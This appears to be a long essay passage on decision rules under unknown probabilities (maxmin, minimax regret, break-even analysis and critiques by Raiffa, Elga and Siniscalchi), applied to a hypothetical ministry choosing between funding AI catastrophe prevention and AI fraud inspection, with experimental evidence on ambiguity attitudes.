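Sunstein's earlier article *Maximin* is more sceptical, concluding that regulators would usually reduce well-being by following the rule. It lists four conditions that would make the rule attractive. In two of them, the worst case is either fairly likely or so bad that eliminating it may make sense on ordinary expected value. The other two are unknown probabilities and "fat tails", meaning that extreme outcomes are more likely than usual. Ambiguity aversion therefore adds to ordinary cost-benefit analysis mainly when the probabilities are unknown.

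### Break-even analysis

Sunstein recommends break-even analysis for regulators who know the range of possible benefits but not how likely each value is. Suppose a cybersecurity rule would cost $100 million and bring benefits of $150 million to $5 billion. Regulators should adopt it, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. Similarly, they shouldn't ban a use of AI that costs society $500 million and brings benefits of $600 million to $500 billion.

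Break-even analysis fails when the ranges of possible costs and benefits overlap too much. Sunstein's example is a technology whose costs could be anything from zero to $900 billion, or even human extinction, and whose benefits could be anything from zero to $900 billion or much more. In the ministry's case, C could be worth much less than D or much more, so officials can't use the analysis to choose between them. But they can stop arguing about whether the probability of catastrophe is 5 or 10 per cent, since both are above the break-even point.

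Decision-makers might wait until they know more. Until 2023, the United States government's guidance on regulatory analysis suggested that agencies consider deferring a decision when they lacked data, but warned that delay also has costs. An agency that lacks data may be unable to calculate those costs. Stefánsson suggests that if the costs of delay are too high, decision-makers could prefer an option that they can easily change later. The ministry could hire technical inspectors who investigate fraud now and can switch to inspecting dangerous systems if the evidence points to greater danger.

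### How bad is the worst case, and what does avoiding it cost?

When break-even analysis gives no answer, Sunstein thinks regulators should ask how bad the worst case is compared with other bad outcomes, and what we lose by avoiding it.

In one of Sunstein's examples, one option leads to either 10 or −5 and another to either 15 or −6. Under maximin, we would choose the first because −5 is better than −6. That is sensible if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if that difference is minor and 15 is far better than 10. He also imagines a technology that would bring at best $2 billion a year and at worst a loss of $10 million. Following maximin would mean banning it, but Sunstein would probably allow it.

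We can apply his questions to the ministry by varying how much documented harm D removes. The table assumes there is enough of this harm for D to remove 12 or 19 units.

| Expected loss under C, compared with D | D removes 6 units | D removes 12 units | D removes 19 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe 10% | 14 lower | 8 lower | 1 lower |
| Probability 2% (best guess) | 2 higher | 8 higher | 15 higher |
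| Probability 0.1% | 5.8 higher | 11.8 higher | 18.8 higher |

Under maxmin, the ministry funds C in all three columns. Sunstein's questions support this choice when D removes 6 units, because the ministry gets much better protection in the worst case for a small loss on its best guess. They count against it when D removes 19 units, because the ministry would give up 15 units on its best guess to improve the worst case by 1.

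When D removes 12 units, the questions don't settle anything. Sunstein accepts this and thinks the hardest cases require a judgment that decision theory can't supply. He considers strong protective measures reasonable if the danger is a real catastrophe and waiting is imprudent, and he accepts that people may end up taking too many precautions.

A critic may say the method uses probabilities after all, because the cost of caution depends on which row of the table we use. Sunstein compares best and worst outcomes, and he claims only that we can often judge roughly how far apart they are. That may be enough for a technology with a $10 million downside. But the ministry's two programmes have almost the same worst outcome, so its officials can't compare them without using probabilities.

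### Many catastrophes and one budget

Other dangers besides AI might also end in catastrophe with unknown probability. Sunstein imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 such dangers. It also faces as many dangers that would be bad or extremely bad but not catastrophic, with known probabilities of between 1 and 90 per cent. It can remove any of these dangers at a high cost. A society that followed maximin would start with the possible catastrophes, and it might have nothing left to spend on the harms that were 90 per cent likely to happen.

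Maxmin expected utility can have the same effect. Suppose there are 20 possible catastrophes, each of which would cause a loss of 1,000 units and has a probability in the ministry's usual range of 0.1 to 10 per cent. There are also 20 lesser disasters, each with a 90 per cent chance of causing a 50-unit loss, and the budget is enough to remove any three of the 40. Maxmin uses the top of the probability range, where removing three catastrophes saves an expected 300 units and removing three lesser disasters saves 135. The ministry therefore spends everything on catastrophes, although at its best guess of 2 per cent this saves only 60 units.

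This calculation assumes that all 20 catastrophes could have a 10 per cent probability at once. If they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 88 per cent, and an official might well reject that scenario as not credible. Estimating the dangers together, rather than one at a time, would then lower the amount the ministry is willing to sacrifice for each.

It also matters whether society can suffer the same loss more than once. Twenty disasters that people survive would add up, and Sunstein's worry applies to them in full, but humanity can go extinct only once. If each of the 20 dangers had an independent 10 per cent chance of causing extinction, removing three would lower the total chance from 88 to 83 per cent and save about 45 units. If the lesser disasters would strike first, even a maxmin ministry would do better to spend the money on them.

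Sunstein also mentions experiments in which people chose how to distribute goods in a society. Most wanted to maximise the average while ensuring that nobody fell below a decent minimum, and he thinks a sensible society might treat precautions the same way. For the ministry, that could mean setting aside enough money to keep documented harms below some level before spending on preventing catastrophe. But its opponents can also appeal to a minimum, since extinction would leave everyone below it.

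### Minimising regret

The ministry doesn't have to spend its whole budget on one programme. Suppose that returns are constant, so half the money buys half the effect, and that only the probability of catastrophe is ambiguous. If x is the share of the budget that goes to C, the good done is

6(1 − x) + 200px

where p is the probability of catastrophe. Maxmin still puts everything into one programme. A ministry that judges by total outcomes looks at p = 10 per cent, where each extra 1 per cent of the budget given to C saves a net 0.14 units, so it gives C everything. A ministry that judges by its own effect looks at p = 0.1 per cent, where the same transfer costs 0.058 units, so it gives D everything.

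Under minimax regret, the ministry would split its budget between the documented harms and the possible catastrophe. This rule minimises the largest regret, meaning the shortfall from what the ministry could have achieved if it had known the probability of the catastrophe.

If the probability is 0.1 per cent, the best choice would have been to give everything to D, so the ministry regrets whatever it gave to C. The regret is 5.8x. If the probability is 10 per cent, the best choice would have been to give everything to C, and the regret is 14(1 − x). Regret is never larger anywhere between those two ends of the range. The ministry therefore wants to make them equal:

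5.8x = 14(1 − x), which gives x = 14/19.8, or about 71 per cent.

| Share of budget to C | Regret if p = 0.1% | Regret if p = 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 7 | 7 |
| 71% | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 100% | 5.8 | 0 | 5.8 |

Under minimax regret, C's share changes gradually with new evidence. It drops to 41 per cent if the top of the range falls to 5 per cent, and rises to 88 per cent if the top rises to 25 per cent. A maxmin ministry that judges by total outcomes would instead switch from giving C nothing to giving it everything as soon as the top of the range passed 3 per cent. Like maxmin, minimax regret doesn't use the best guess.

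A more serious defect is that the split can depend on programmes that nobody would fund. Suppose a proposed AI system would remove all 10 units of documented harm but multiply the probability of catastrophe by 1.3. The ministry gives it no money. But if the probability turned out to be 0.1 per cent, this system would have been the best choice, so the ministry now has more to regret about spending on C. Recalculating gives C only 52 per cent of the budget. It's hard to explain why a rejected proposal should move a fifth of the budget from preventing catastrophe to preventing fraud.

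### When ambiguity aversion favours diversifying

Spreading money, which is common advice when we don't know what works, protects an ambiguity-averse donor only if her options can't all turn out badly together, as with remedies for two rival theories about the source of the AI danger. Buchak considers a donor who has $200 for two charities. Each $100 does 2 units of good if the charity's approach works and 1 if it doesn't, and the donor thinks each approach has between a 25 and 75 per cent chance of working. The table shows the lowest expected good.

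| | The two chances are unrelated | The two chances always add up to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| $200 to one charity | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| $100 to each | 2.5 | 3 |

When the chances always add up to 100 per cent, the split is worth 3 units whatever the true probabilities are. An ambiguity-averse donor may then prefer to split even if one charity looks slightly worse.

This is no reason to divide money between C and D, because doubt about the danger of AI is not evidence of how well a fraud programme works.

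The result also assumes that the world has no existing ambiguity that one of the charities could reduce. If it does, Buchak says, an ambiguity-averse donor might give everything to that charity. This is why a maxmin ministry concerned with total outcomes doesn't split its budget when C is sure to work. If a donor knows that many others are funding one approach, she may also be able to reduce the total ambiguity by giving all her money to a rival approach. A small country whose allies have all backed the same kind of safety research might do better to fund a different kind than to copy them.

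### Diminishing returns

A ministry that doesn't mind ambiguity may still have a good reason to split its budget. The first inspectors it hires will probably catch the worst frauds, and the first safety grants will probably go to the most promising research, so later money does less good in either area.

Suppose that a quarter of the budget buys half of either programme's full effect, and more generally that the effect grows with the square root of the money. The good done is then 6√(1 − x) + 200p√x, and the rules recommend these shares for C:

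| Rule | Constant returns | Diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess of 2% | 0% | 31% |
| Maxmin, judging by own effect | 0% | 0.1% |
| Minimax regret | 71% | 56% |
| Maxmin, judging by total outcomes | 100% | 92% |

The ministry that uses its best guess now gives C nearly a third of the money, although C would still do less good than D if each got the whole budget. Maxmin still changes the shares a lot, so the choice of rule matters, but with diminishing returns the disagreement is mostly about proportions. The two camps in the argument over AI priorities may disagree less than they seem to if the most useful work on both problems is still unfunded.

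Economists have also used diminishing returns to estimate how much a country should spend. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models a society that faces a single risk of extinction from AI at the end of ten years. Spending reduces the risk, but each extra dollar reduces it less, and no amount of spending can remove all of it. The baseline assumes that the risk is 1 per cent, that half of it is removable, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. It values a life at $10 million, as American regulators commonly do, and gives no weight to future generations.

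Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year, which cuts the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best share averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson 2026). In a third of the simulations, however, the best policy was to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or spending hardly reduced it.

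The 8.1 per cent is an average of the right answers for governments that each know how dangerous AI is and how well spending works. A government that knows neither faces a different problem. We can see what maxmin would recommend by solving Jones's equation for the ministry's range of probabilities, keeping the other baseline values:

| Risk of extinction if nobody spends | Best share of GDP if half the risk is removable | If a fifth is removable |
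|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 5.9% |
| 2% | 23.2% | about 13% |
| 10% | about 40% | about 30% |

At any level of spending, a government is worse off if the risk is higher or if less of it is removable. A maxmin government therefore plans for the highest credible risk and the smallest credible removable share. If those are 10 per cent and 20 per cent, it spends about 30 per cent of GDP a year, compared with 23.2 per cent if it is sure that the risk is 2 per cent and that 50 per cent of it is removable. But if it can't rule out that only 1 per cent of the risk is removable, it spends nothing.

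These amounts are enormous even though the model counts only people alive now. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, agree that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on catastrophes than governments do today. They warn against basing policy on the value of all future generations, because governments would then have to reduce the risk even at extreme cost to people now, and they think a democratic government can't adopt such a policy. A ministry that accepted their advice would spend no more than its own citizens would pay to protect themselves, which in Jones's model could still be a large share of national income.

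## Should a public decision-maker be ambiguity averse?

These calculations all assume that the ministry is right to be cautious about unknown odds. At its best guess of 2 per cent, programme D has the lower expected loss, so the ministry funds C only if it gives the top of its range more weight than it thinks the evidence supports. Officials may act on that extra weight if it is a reasonable response to poor evidence, but if it is a mistake, they should correct it before spending public money.

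### Raiffa's coin

Howard Raiffa, who had made the usual choices with Ellsberg's three-colour urn and felt guilty about it, published a reply to Ellsberg in 1961. Most people who face that urn, with its 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones, prefer a bet on red to one on black, but prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Raiffa's argument puts these bets into two tickets, each of which depends on a fair coin:

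- Ticket 1 is a bet on red if the coin lands heads, and on "black or yellow" if it lands tails.
- Ticket 2 is a bet on black if the coin lands heads, and on "red or yellow" if it lands tails.

Whichever way the coin lands, ticket 1 gives the player the bet she likes better, so it seems that she should prefer ticket 1. But the two tickets have the same chance of winning:

| Ball drawn | Ticket 1 wins on | Ticket 2 wins on |
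|---|---|---|
| Red | heads | tails |
| Black | tails | heads |
| Yellow | tails | tails |

Each ticket has an even chance of paying $100, whatever the colour of the ball.

A defender of maxmin can agree that the tickets are equally good but deny that the player's preferences commit her to ticket 1. Ticket 2 combines two ambiguous bets that cancel each other's ambiguity. The cautious player from earlier, who treats black or yellow, taken separately, as if there were only 20 balls of that color, values a $100 bet on black at about $22 and one on "red or yellow" at about $56. Those average $39, but she values the ticket that combines them at $50. Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions allow a combination to be worth more than the average of its parts.

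The player's preferences change once the coin is tossed. If she holds ticket 2 and the coin lands heads, she has a bet on black and will pay up to $11 to swap it for a bet on red, which she values at $33. If it lands tails, she has a bet on "red or yellow" and will pay up to $11 to swap it for "black or yellow", which she values at $67. Before the toss, she knows she will be willing to pay up to $11 either way, yet she wouldn't pay anything to exchange ticket 2 for ticket 1.

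### The sure-thing principle and a way to misuse it

To illustrate the principle she is breaking, Savage described a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant. The businessman decides that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Republican would win. So he should buy now, although he doesn't know who will win. Savage thought hardly any other principle of decision was so readily accepted.

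The principle only holds if the decision doesn't change how likely the event is. It doesn't apply here, because Programme C exists to make the catastrophe less likely. Without that condition, the ministry should ignore the catastrophe and fund D. If the catastrophe happens, the total loss is 1,004 with D and 1,010 with C. If it doesn't, the losses are 4 and 10. D is better by 6 units in both cases. By the same reasoning, a householder should never lock the front door, because locking up is a nuisance whether or not a burglar gets in.

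The ministry has to apply the principle to facts it can't change, such as how dangerous AI would be if nobody did anything more. The principle doesn't immediately settle the choice between C and D, because D is better if the danger is 0.1 per cent and C is better if it is 10 per cent. It does rule out a pattern like the one in Raiffa's example, in which the ministry would switch programmes after any possible piece of news but refuses to switch before hearing it.

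### Elga's two bets on the weather

The philosopher Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person never has a range of probabilities. In his example, someone offers you two bets about whether it will rain tomorrow. You hear about both in advance, and you learn nothing about the weather between the two offers.

- The *dry bet* wins you $15 if it stays dry and loses you $10 if it rains.
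- The *rain bet* wins you $15 if it rains and loses you $10 if it stays dry.

If you take both bets, you gain $5 for certain. You might reasonably take only one if you feel confident about the weather, but Elga says it can't be rational to refuse both. A person with a single probability for rain never refuses both, because she likes the dry bet whenever she puts the chance of rain below 60 per cent and the rain bet whenever she puts it above 40 per cent.

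When a person's range for the probability of rain runs from 10 to 80 per cent, the dry bet has a worst-case expected loss of $5 and the rain bet has one of $7.50. If she applies maxmin to each bet separately, she refuses both and misses the $5 that taking both would guarantee. E-admissibility and maximality also allow her to refuse each bet. Levi accepted this consequence because he thought it was unavoidable once rational people may have indeterminate probabilities.

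Elga considers several repairs. The bettor could use the midpoint of her range, 45 per cent, but then she would have to value a $100 ticket on rain at $45. It seems odd that evidence too thin to justify an exact probability could justify an exact price. She could narrow her range whenever she acts, so that refusing the dry bet makes her think rain is likely, but refusing a bet is no evidence about the weather. Or she could plan to accept the rain bet after refusing the dry one. Elga objects that, once she has refused the dry bet, the rain bet offers her exactly what it would have offered if nobody had mentioned the dry one. If she cares only about money, her earlier refusal gives her no reason to treat the rain bet differently.

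Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, answer that someone with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend maxmin in particular, and the rule does avoid the problem here. If the player has already taken the dry bet, her expected result is anywhere from a $5 loss to a $12.50 gain. Adding the rain bet turns this into a certain $5 gain, so she takes it. If she looks ahead, she sees that accepting the dry bet leads to a certain $5 gain and refusing it leads to nothing, so she accepts both bets. She has to count the bets she already holds when she considers a new one, but she needs no special rule about keeping to plans.

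This solution works for a person who cares about the total outcome. Someone who judges each action by its own effect still sees a possible expected loss of $7.50 from the rain bet, whatever else she holds, and refuses it. Governments can make the same mistake when each department applies a cautious rule to its own proposal and nobody adds up the proposals' effects.

### Paying not to know

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) raise a different objection in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*. They argue that if we accept Ellsberg's choices as rational, we must also accept behaviour most economists would call absurd, such as caring about sunk costs and avoiding information.

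The three-colour urn shows how someone could refuse free information. The cautious player must choose between a $100 bet on "red or yellow" and one on "black or yellow". She thinks there are between 20 and 40 black balls. Before she chooses, a friend who has seen the drawn ball offers to tell her whether it is yellow. If it is, she wins with either bet, but otherwise she must choose between red and black.

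| Chance of winning | If 20 balls are black | If 40 balls are black | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Red or yellow", without the news | 78% | 56% | 56% |
| "Black or yellow", without the news | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Red, after hearing "not yellow" | 60% | 43% | 43% |
| Black, after hearing "not yellow" | 40% | 57% | 40% |

Without the news, she bets on "black or yellow", which she values at $67. If she hears that the ball isn't yellow, she will choose red, because 43 per cent is better than 40. She can foresee this, so listening to her friend amounts to holding "red or yellow", which she values in advance at only $56. She would therefore pay up to $11 to keep her friend quiet. The ministry had the same problem when it would have accepted a loss of 2 units to avoid news about AI incidents, because any news would have widened its range.

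The smooth model also has this defect, in a milder form. If the player gives equal weight to 20 and 40 black balls and the curve φ is logarithmic, she still switches to red after the news, but she would pay only about 93 cents to avoid hearing it.

An official who uses a single best guess has no reason to avoid free information. In the earlier example, one camp of experts puts the probability of catastrophe at 10 per cent and the other at 0.1 per cent, and the official's weighted average is 2 per cent. If a study could show which camp was right, she would fund C in one case and D in the other. Her expected loss would drop from 24 to about 21.3, so the study is worth up to 2.7 units to her.

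A player can avoid the problem by deciding in advance to bet on black if the ball isn't yellow, and sticking to it. But then sunk costs can affect her choice. Suppose she wins $100 on yellow only if she first pays $10. If she pays, her best plan is to win on black or yellow, so she must bet on black when she hears "not yellow". If she doesn't pay, her best bet is red. Once she knows the ball isn't yellow, the $10 is gone and she can't win the yellow prize, but her choice between red and black still depends on whether she paid.

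### Two out of three

The economist Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that the player in the information example dislikes losing control over her later choices, not the information itself. If she could commit in advance to betting on black whenever the ball isn't yellow, the news wouldn't make her worse off.

In a variation that Siniscalchi describes, a player without information must choose between betting on "red or yellow" and betting on black alone. If she learns whether the ball is yellow, she can choose her bet accordingly and so cover both black and yellow. With the figures above, the bet is worth $67 to her if she has this information and can commit, compared with $56 without the information. If she can't commit, she will switch to red, and this exactly cancels the benefit of the information.

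Siniscalchi's title refers to three things that a theory of choice can't fully combine:

- room for any attitude to ambiguity;
- *consequentialism*, which means that only what can still happen affects a choice;
- *dynamic consistency*, which means that people carry out the plan they judged best at the start.

Keeping both dynamic consistency and consequentialism in full commits a person to Savage's sure-thing principle, which rules out Ellsberg's choices. Siniscalchi gives up dynamic consistency and assumes that people foresee their own changes of mind. Others give up consequentialism, which leads to the sunk-cost behaviour, and Siniscalchi says he shares some of the misgivings about that. He argues that a person who has thought hard about her inconsistent preferences and still holds them has made no error, and that critics who find them embarrassing are reporting their own tastes.

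This is a good defence of a private person betting her own money. It is weaker for an official, who has to explain to other people why the ministry paid to remain ignorant and can hardly justify that by saying she feels no shame. But an official also has an easier solution than the player does, because institutions can commit themselves in ways that people often can't. Before an independent evaluation of AI agents reports its results, the ministry could publish what each result would lead it to fund. Elga asks why anyone should keep to a plan if breaking it has no consequences. Breaking a ministry's published plan would have consequences, because companies and researchers would have hired staff based on it.

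The objections fall on different rules:

| Objection | Maxmin | Smooth model | Rules that only exclude options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raiffa's tickets | Applies | Applies | Doesn't apply, because these rules allow either bet in each pair |
| Elga's two bets | Applies if she judges each bet separately | Applies if she judges each bet separately and is averse enough | Applies, because they allow her to refuse both |
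| Paying to avoid free information | Applies | Applies, usually at a lower price | They allow it but never require it |

None of these objections touches someone who uses one probability and maximises expected utility.

### When the evidence doesn't support a number

The case for ambiguity aversion begins with cases where the evidence doesn't support any single probability. Elga, who goes on to argue against using ranges of probabilities, gives a fair example of why people want them. A stranger pulls three things out of a bag: a regular tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. No theory or record helps us judge how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, and 54 per cent seems no better supported than 18 or 91. The philosopher James Joyce, whom Elga quotes, holds that the proper response to incomplete evidence is to refrain from assigning a precise probability.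 On this view, someone who says "54 per cent" claims knowledge she doesn't have, and better computers wouldn't give it to her.

In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) consider a public official who must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborn babies. The vaccine will prevent deaths from a virus but may cause some itself, and nobody knows the probability of dying from either. Some babies will probably die whatever she decides, and she may have to face their parents or the parents' lawyers. Gilboa and colleagues think it would be irrational for her to pick a probability arbitrarily and act as if she knew it.

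They point out that Savage's postulates require only that a person's choices be consistent. Someone who is certain that smoking is harmless can satisfy all of them, and no evidence will ever change his mind, because a probability of zero stays at zero. They therefore also require beliefs to have some support in data and reasoning. When the evidence is thin, an official may be unable to meet both requirements. She can choose an arbitrary probability and be consistent, or admit her ignorance and violate the sure-thing principle. They conclude that there may be no perfectly rational choice, only more or less rational ones, and they admit that the cautious option has drawbacks too.

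Their two solutions help the AI ministry less than the vaccine official. One is to fall back on a default, as doctors do with common practice, and the other is to plan for the worst case. A ministry whose existing work is on fraud would fund D if it followed its default and C if it planned for the worst case, and admitting its ignorance doesn't help it choose between the two approaches.

Maxmin may also admit less ignorance than it seems to. In the choice between C and D, a maxmin ministry behaves like one that is certain the probability is 10 per cent. Elga's complaint about the midpoint applies here with more force, since few people who think 2 per cent is too precise would be happier with 10. A defender can correctly reply that the ministry doesn't believe the probability is 10 per cent, and would use the bottom of its range if it were offered a bet that paid out in a catastrophe. But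 this doesn't give a reason for basing policy on the top of the range.

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that the literature hasn't shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational responses to ambiguity. But Nehring thinks there is a rational response, which is to look for robust choices, ones that hold up across the credible probabilities, rather than to avoid ambiguity. Nehring argues that such choices legitimately depend on the context and may break the usual consistency conditions.

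An official has a further reason to consider the whole range, because she answers to people who hold different beliefs. A citizen who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent thinks C is 5.8 units worse than D, while one who puts it at 10 per cent thinks D is 14 units worse than C. Neither will accept a best guess of 2 per cent if the ministry can't explain where it came from. Under maxmin, the more worried citizen gets her way completely. If the ministry instead wants to minimise the largest complaint, it should use minimax regret, which gives C 71 per cent of the money when returns are constant and leaves each of these citizens with a complaint of 4.1 units. The need to justify a policy to everyone is therefore a reason to consider the whole range, but it supports compromise at least as well as it supports caution.

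### Whose attitude should count?

If ambiguity aversion is at least permissible, the calculation has to use someone's degree of aversion. Buchak ends her article on charitable giving with two questions. The first is whether giving is an individual enterprise, in which each donor takes what others do as given, or a collective one, in which donors ask what their money achieves together. The second is whether to use the givers' attitudes, the attitudes of the people they want to help, or an objectively correct attitude.

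The first question is fairly easy for a ministry. It spends public money on a shared purpose, so it should ask what its whole budget achieves. Doing so also helps it avoid a problem that donors can create when each focuses on the difference their own gift makes, which is that their combined choices can turn out worse by their own standards.

The official's own attitude to ambiguity has the weakest claim to guide the decision. A minister who is nervous about unknown odds is entitled to avoid them when investing her own savings, but the government shouldn't choose C just because she was appointed instead of a calmer colleague.

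The case for using the public's attitude is stronger, since the public pays and bears the losses. Buchak expects that using either the givers' or the recipients' attitudes will tend to lead to caution, because many people dislike ambiguity. But the ministry would need a way to combine attitudes that differ. For example, three equally large groups of citizens might have pessimism weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, while all accepting the ministry's range and caring about total losses. Anyone whose weight is above about 0.29 would prefer C. C is therefore better at the average weight of 0.4, but two of the three groups would prefer D. Buchak also notes, citing James Snowden, that different options help different people. The victims of fraud under C are not the same people who gain from a lower risk of catastrophe, at least not to the same degree, and the answer can depend on whether officials first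 add up outcomes across people or across possible futures.

Whether the public's ambiguity aversion should count depends on whether it is rational. Officials respect what voters care about, but they don't usually copy voters' mistakes about facts. If most voters thought a bridge could hold twice its real limit, officials still wouldn't allow that load on it. Someone who agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein will treat ambiguity aversion like a factual mistake, while someone who agrees with Siniscalchi will treat it as something voters care about.

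That leaves the possibility that one attitude is objectively correct. The philosophers Thomas Rowe and Alex Voorhoeve defend caution under "severe uncertainty", when a decision-maker can't give precise probabilities to all the relevant outcomes, and combine it with a concern for equality. Buchak cites them, along with writers on the precautionary principle such as Gardiner, in connection with the view that morality requires ambiguity aversion in choices that affect others.

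If morality requires caution, the ministry should fund C even if most voters don't mind ambiguity. If morality only allows caution, officials need another reason to impose it, and the obvious one is the public's attitude to ambiguity. A concern for equality could count against funding C, since documented harms fall heavily on particular people, often poor or old ones, while extinction would fall on everybody.

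### Choosing a best guess and defending it

An official who finds the case against ambiguity aversion more convincing can drop it, but she then has to produce a single probability of catastrophe. With the ministry's figures, the choice depends only on whether that probability is above the break-even point of 3 per cent, so pessimism weights and the shape of φ no longer matter.

A decision-maker who rejects ambiguity aversion should still take the high estimates into account. Her best guess should be a weighted average of the candidate probabilities, so a few high ones can raise it a lot. If she is nine-tenths sure that the danger is 0.6 per cent but gives a one-in-ten chance to 25 per cent, her average is 3.04 per cent and she should fund C. A colleague who dismisses the 25 per cent estimate gets 0.6 per cent and funds D. They disagree about whether that estimate deserves a one-in-ten chance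 or none, and each should be able to say what evidence would change her mind.

The 3 per cent threshold also assumes that C cuts the danger by a fifth. If she expects C to cut the danger by only a tenth, however great the danger is, she has to defend a probability above 6 per cent before she can fund it.

The complaint that Gilboa and colleagues made about the vaccine also applies to her. If she funds D because her best guess is 2 per cent, someone will ask why it isn't 4, and she can't easily settle the question with the surveys and models available to her.

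## How people and officials respond to unknown probabilities

Officials who want to take the public's attitude to ambiguity into account have to find out what it is. A common view is that voters and politicians are ambiguity averse, which leads them to neglect AI catastrophe and prefer to deal with harms they can count.

One reason to doubt this claim is that aversion to an ambiguous danger should make people do more about it, at least if they trust the remedy, as with the player who paid $60 to cancel her debt. The claim also depends on people disliking unknown odds whatever is at stake, and experiments have found that they don't always.

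### Gains and losses, likely and unlikely

In Ellsberg's urn experiments, players can only win money, and their chances of winning are never very small. *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception* (Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann, 2015) reports that Ellsberg suggested fifty years later that researchers might have found so much ambiguity aversion because they had stuck to bets like these. With other bets, people might hope that the unknown odds were better than the known ones.

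A review by Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen found a fourfold pattern. People tend to avoid ambiguity when they will probably win or have a small chance of losing, and often seek it when they have a small chance of winning or will probably lose. One possible explanation is that people who don't know the odds make estimates closer to the middle. Large chances then feel smaller than they are, and small chances feel larger, which makes an unlikely prize more attractive and an unlikely loss more frightening.

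Earlier studies of the four cases had used very different designs, so Kocher and colleagues tested them all in the same way. They gave €20 to each of 501 people, whose average age was 24.5, and showed each person only one kind of bet. Participants picked a colour before reading any instructions, so nobody could rig the bets against them. They then chose to draw from either a bag with a known mix of 100 coloured chips or a bag with an unknown mix. The chance of drawing their colour from the unknown bag was about a half when there were two possible colours and about a tenth when there were ten.

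Participants also made nine choices between the unknown bag and bags with different known odds. If someone prefers the unknown bag to a known 19 per cent chance of losing €20, but prefers a known 16 per cent chance to the unknown bag, then the unknown bag is about as bad to them as a 17.5 per cent chance. In the four groups below, between 63 and 78 per cent of people chose as someone who didn't mind ambiguity would.

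| Bet | Fourfold pattern | Chose the unknown bag (everyone) | Chose the unknown bag (people who were clearly not neutral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of winning €20 | Avoid ambiguity | 39% of 72 | 15% of 26 |
| One-in-ten chance of winning €20 | Seek it | 58% of 71 | 71% of 21 |
| Even chance of losing €20 | Seek it | 48% of 73 | 65% of 17 |
| One-in-ten chance of losing €20 | Avoid it | 63% of 73 | 28% of 25 |

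The fourfold pattern appears only in the last column, which covers a minority of the participants. Across all participants, Kocher and colleagues found significant aversion only for the even chance of winning, which is Ellsberg's case. For the unlikely loss, most people preferred the unknown bag. Of the 48 people in that group whose list answers looked neutral, about 39 had chosen the unknown bag. Indifferent people could have picked either bag, but such a lopsided split suggests that many of the 48 slightly preferred the unknown odds.

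The list could have produced some of the pattern. For the unlikely loss, it offered five known probabilities above 10 per cent and only three below, so people who answered carelessly would tend to look ambiguity averse. But most of the 25 people in the last row also avoided the unknown bag in the earlier direct choice, which didn't involve a list. Samples of 17 to 26 people are too small to give precise percentages. The published version, *Ambiguity aversion is not universal* (2018), also concludes that people are mostly neutral or ambiguity seeking when a bet involves losses or small chances.

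Other experiments have found similar differences. Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015), in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, used movements in stock indices instead of coloured chips and found all four parts of the pattern. l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2018), in *Off the charts*, studied almost 3,000 students in 30 countries and found ambiguity aversion for gains in every country, but much weaker aversion for losses.

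### Where an AI catastrophe fits

For most people, an AI catastrophe is an unlikely loss. In the experiment's bet on an unlikely loss, the natural estimate of the chance of losing was 10 per cent. The 24 people who gave usable list answers and had a clear attitude to that bet treated the unknown bag, on median, like a known 15 per cent chance. If the ministry raised its best guess in the same proportion, from 2 to 3 per cent, programme C would be exactly as good as D. The median for everyone who faced the bet was 9 per cent, and adjusting in that proportion would lower the ministry's guess to 1.8 per cent, so it would fund D. Evidence from the same experiment can therefore support either programme, though nobody knows whether these proportions hold at probabilities this small.

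Not everyone considers a catastrophe unlikely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event, in which the median estimate of the probability before the event was between 40 and 60 per cent. People who chose to attend are hardly typical. But for anyone who shares their view, the catastrophe is a likely loss, and people facing likely losses tend to be neutral toward ambiguity or to seek it. They may therefore find some comfort in the odds being unknown.

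A person can also consider what her own money would achieve instead of the state of the world. Even if the danger were known to be 4 per cent, C would have less than a 1 per cent chance of averting a catastrophe. People tend to like unknown odds when a gain is this unlikely. The table applies the fourfold pattern to each way of seeing the choice.

| How someone sees the choice | Kind of bet | Typical attitude | Effect on support for C |
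|---|---|---|---|
| AI probably won't cause a catastrophe, but it might | Unlikely loss | Avoids ambiguity | Raises it |
| AI will probably cause a catastrophe | Likely loss | Seeks ambiguity | Lowers it |
| My money has a small chance of averting a catastrophe | Unlikely gain | Seeks ambiguity | Raises it |
| My money will probably avert a catastrophe | Likely gain | Avoids ambiguity | Lowers it |
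| My money might make things worse | Unlikely loss | Avoids ambiguity | Lowers it |

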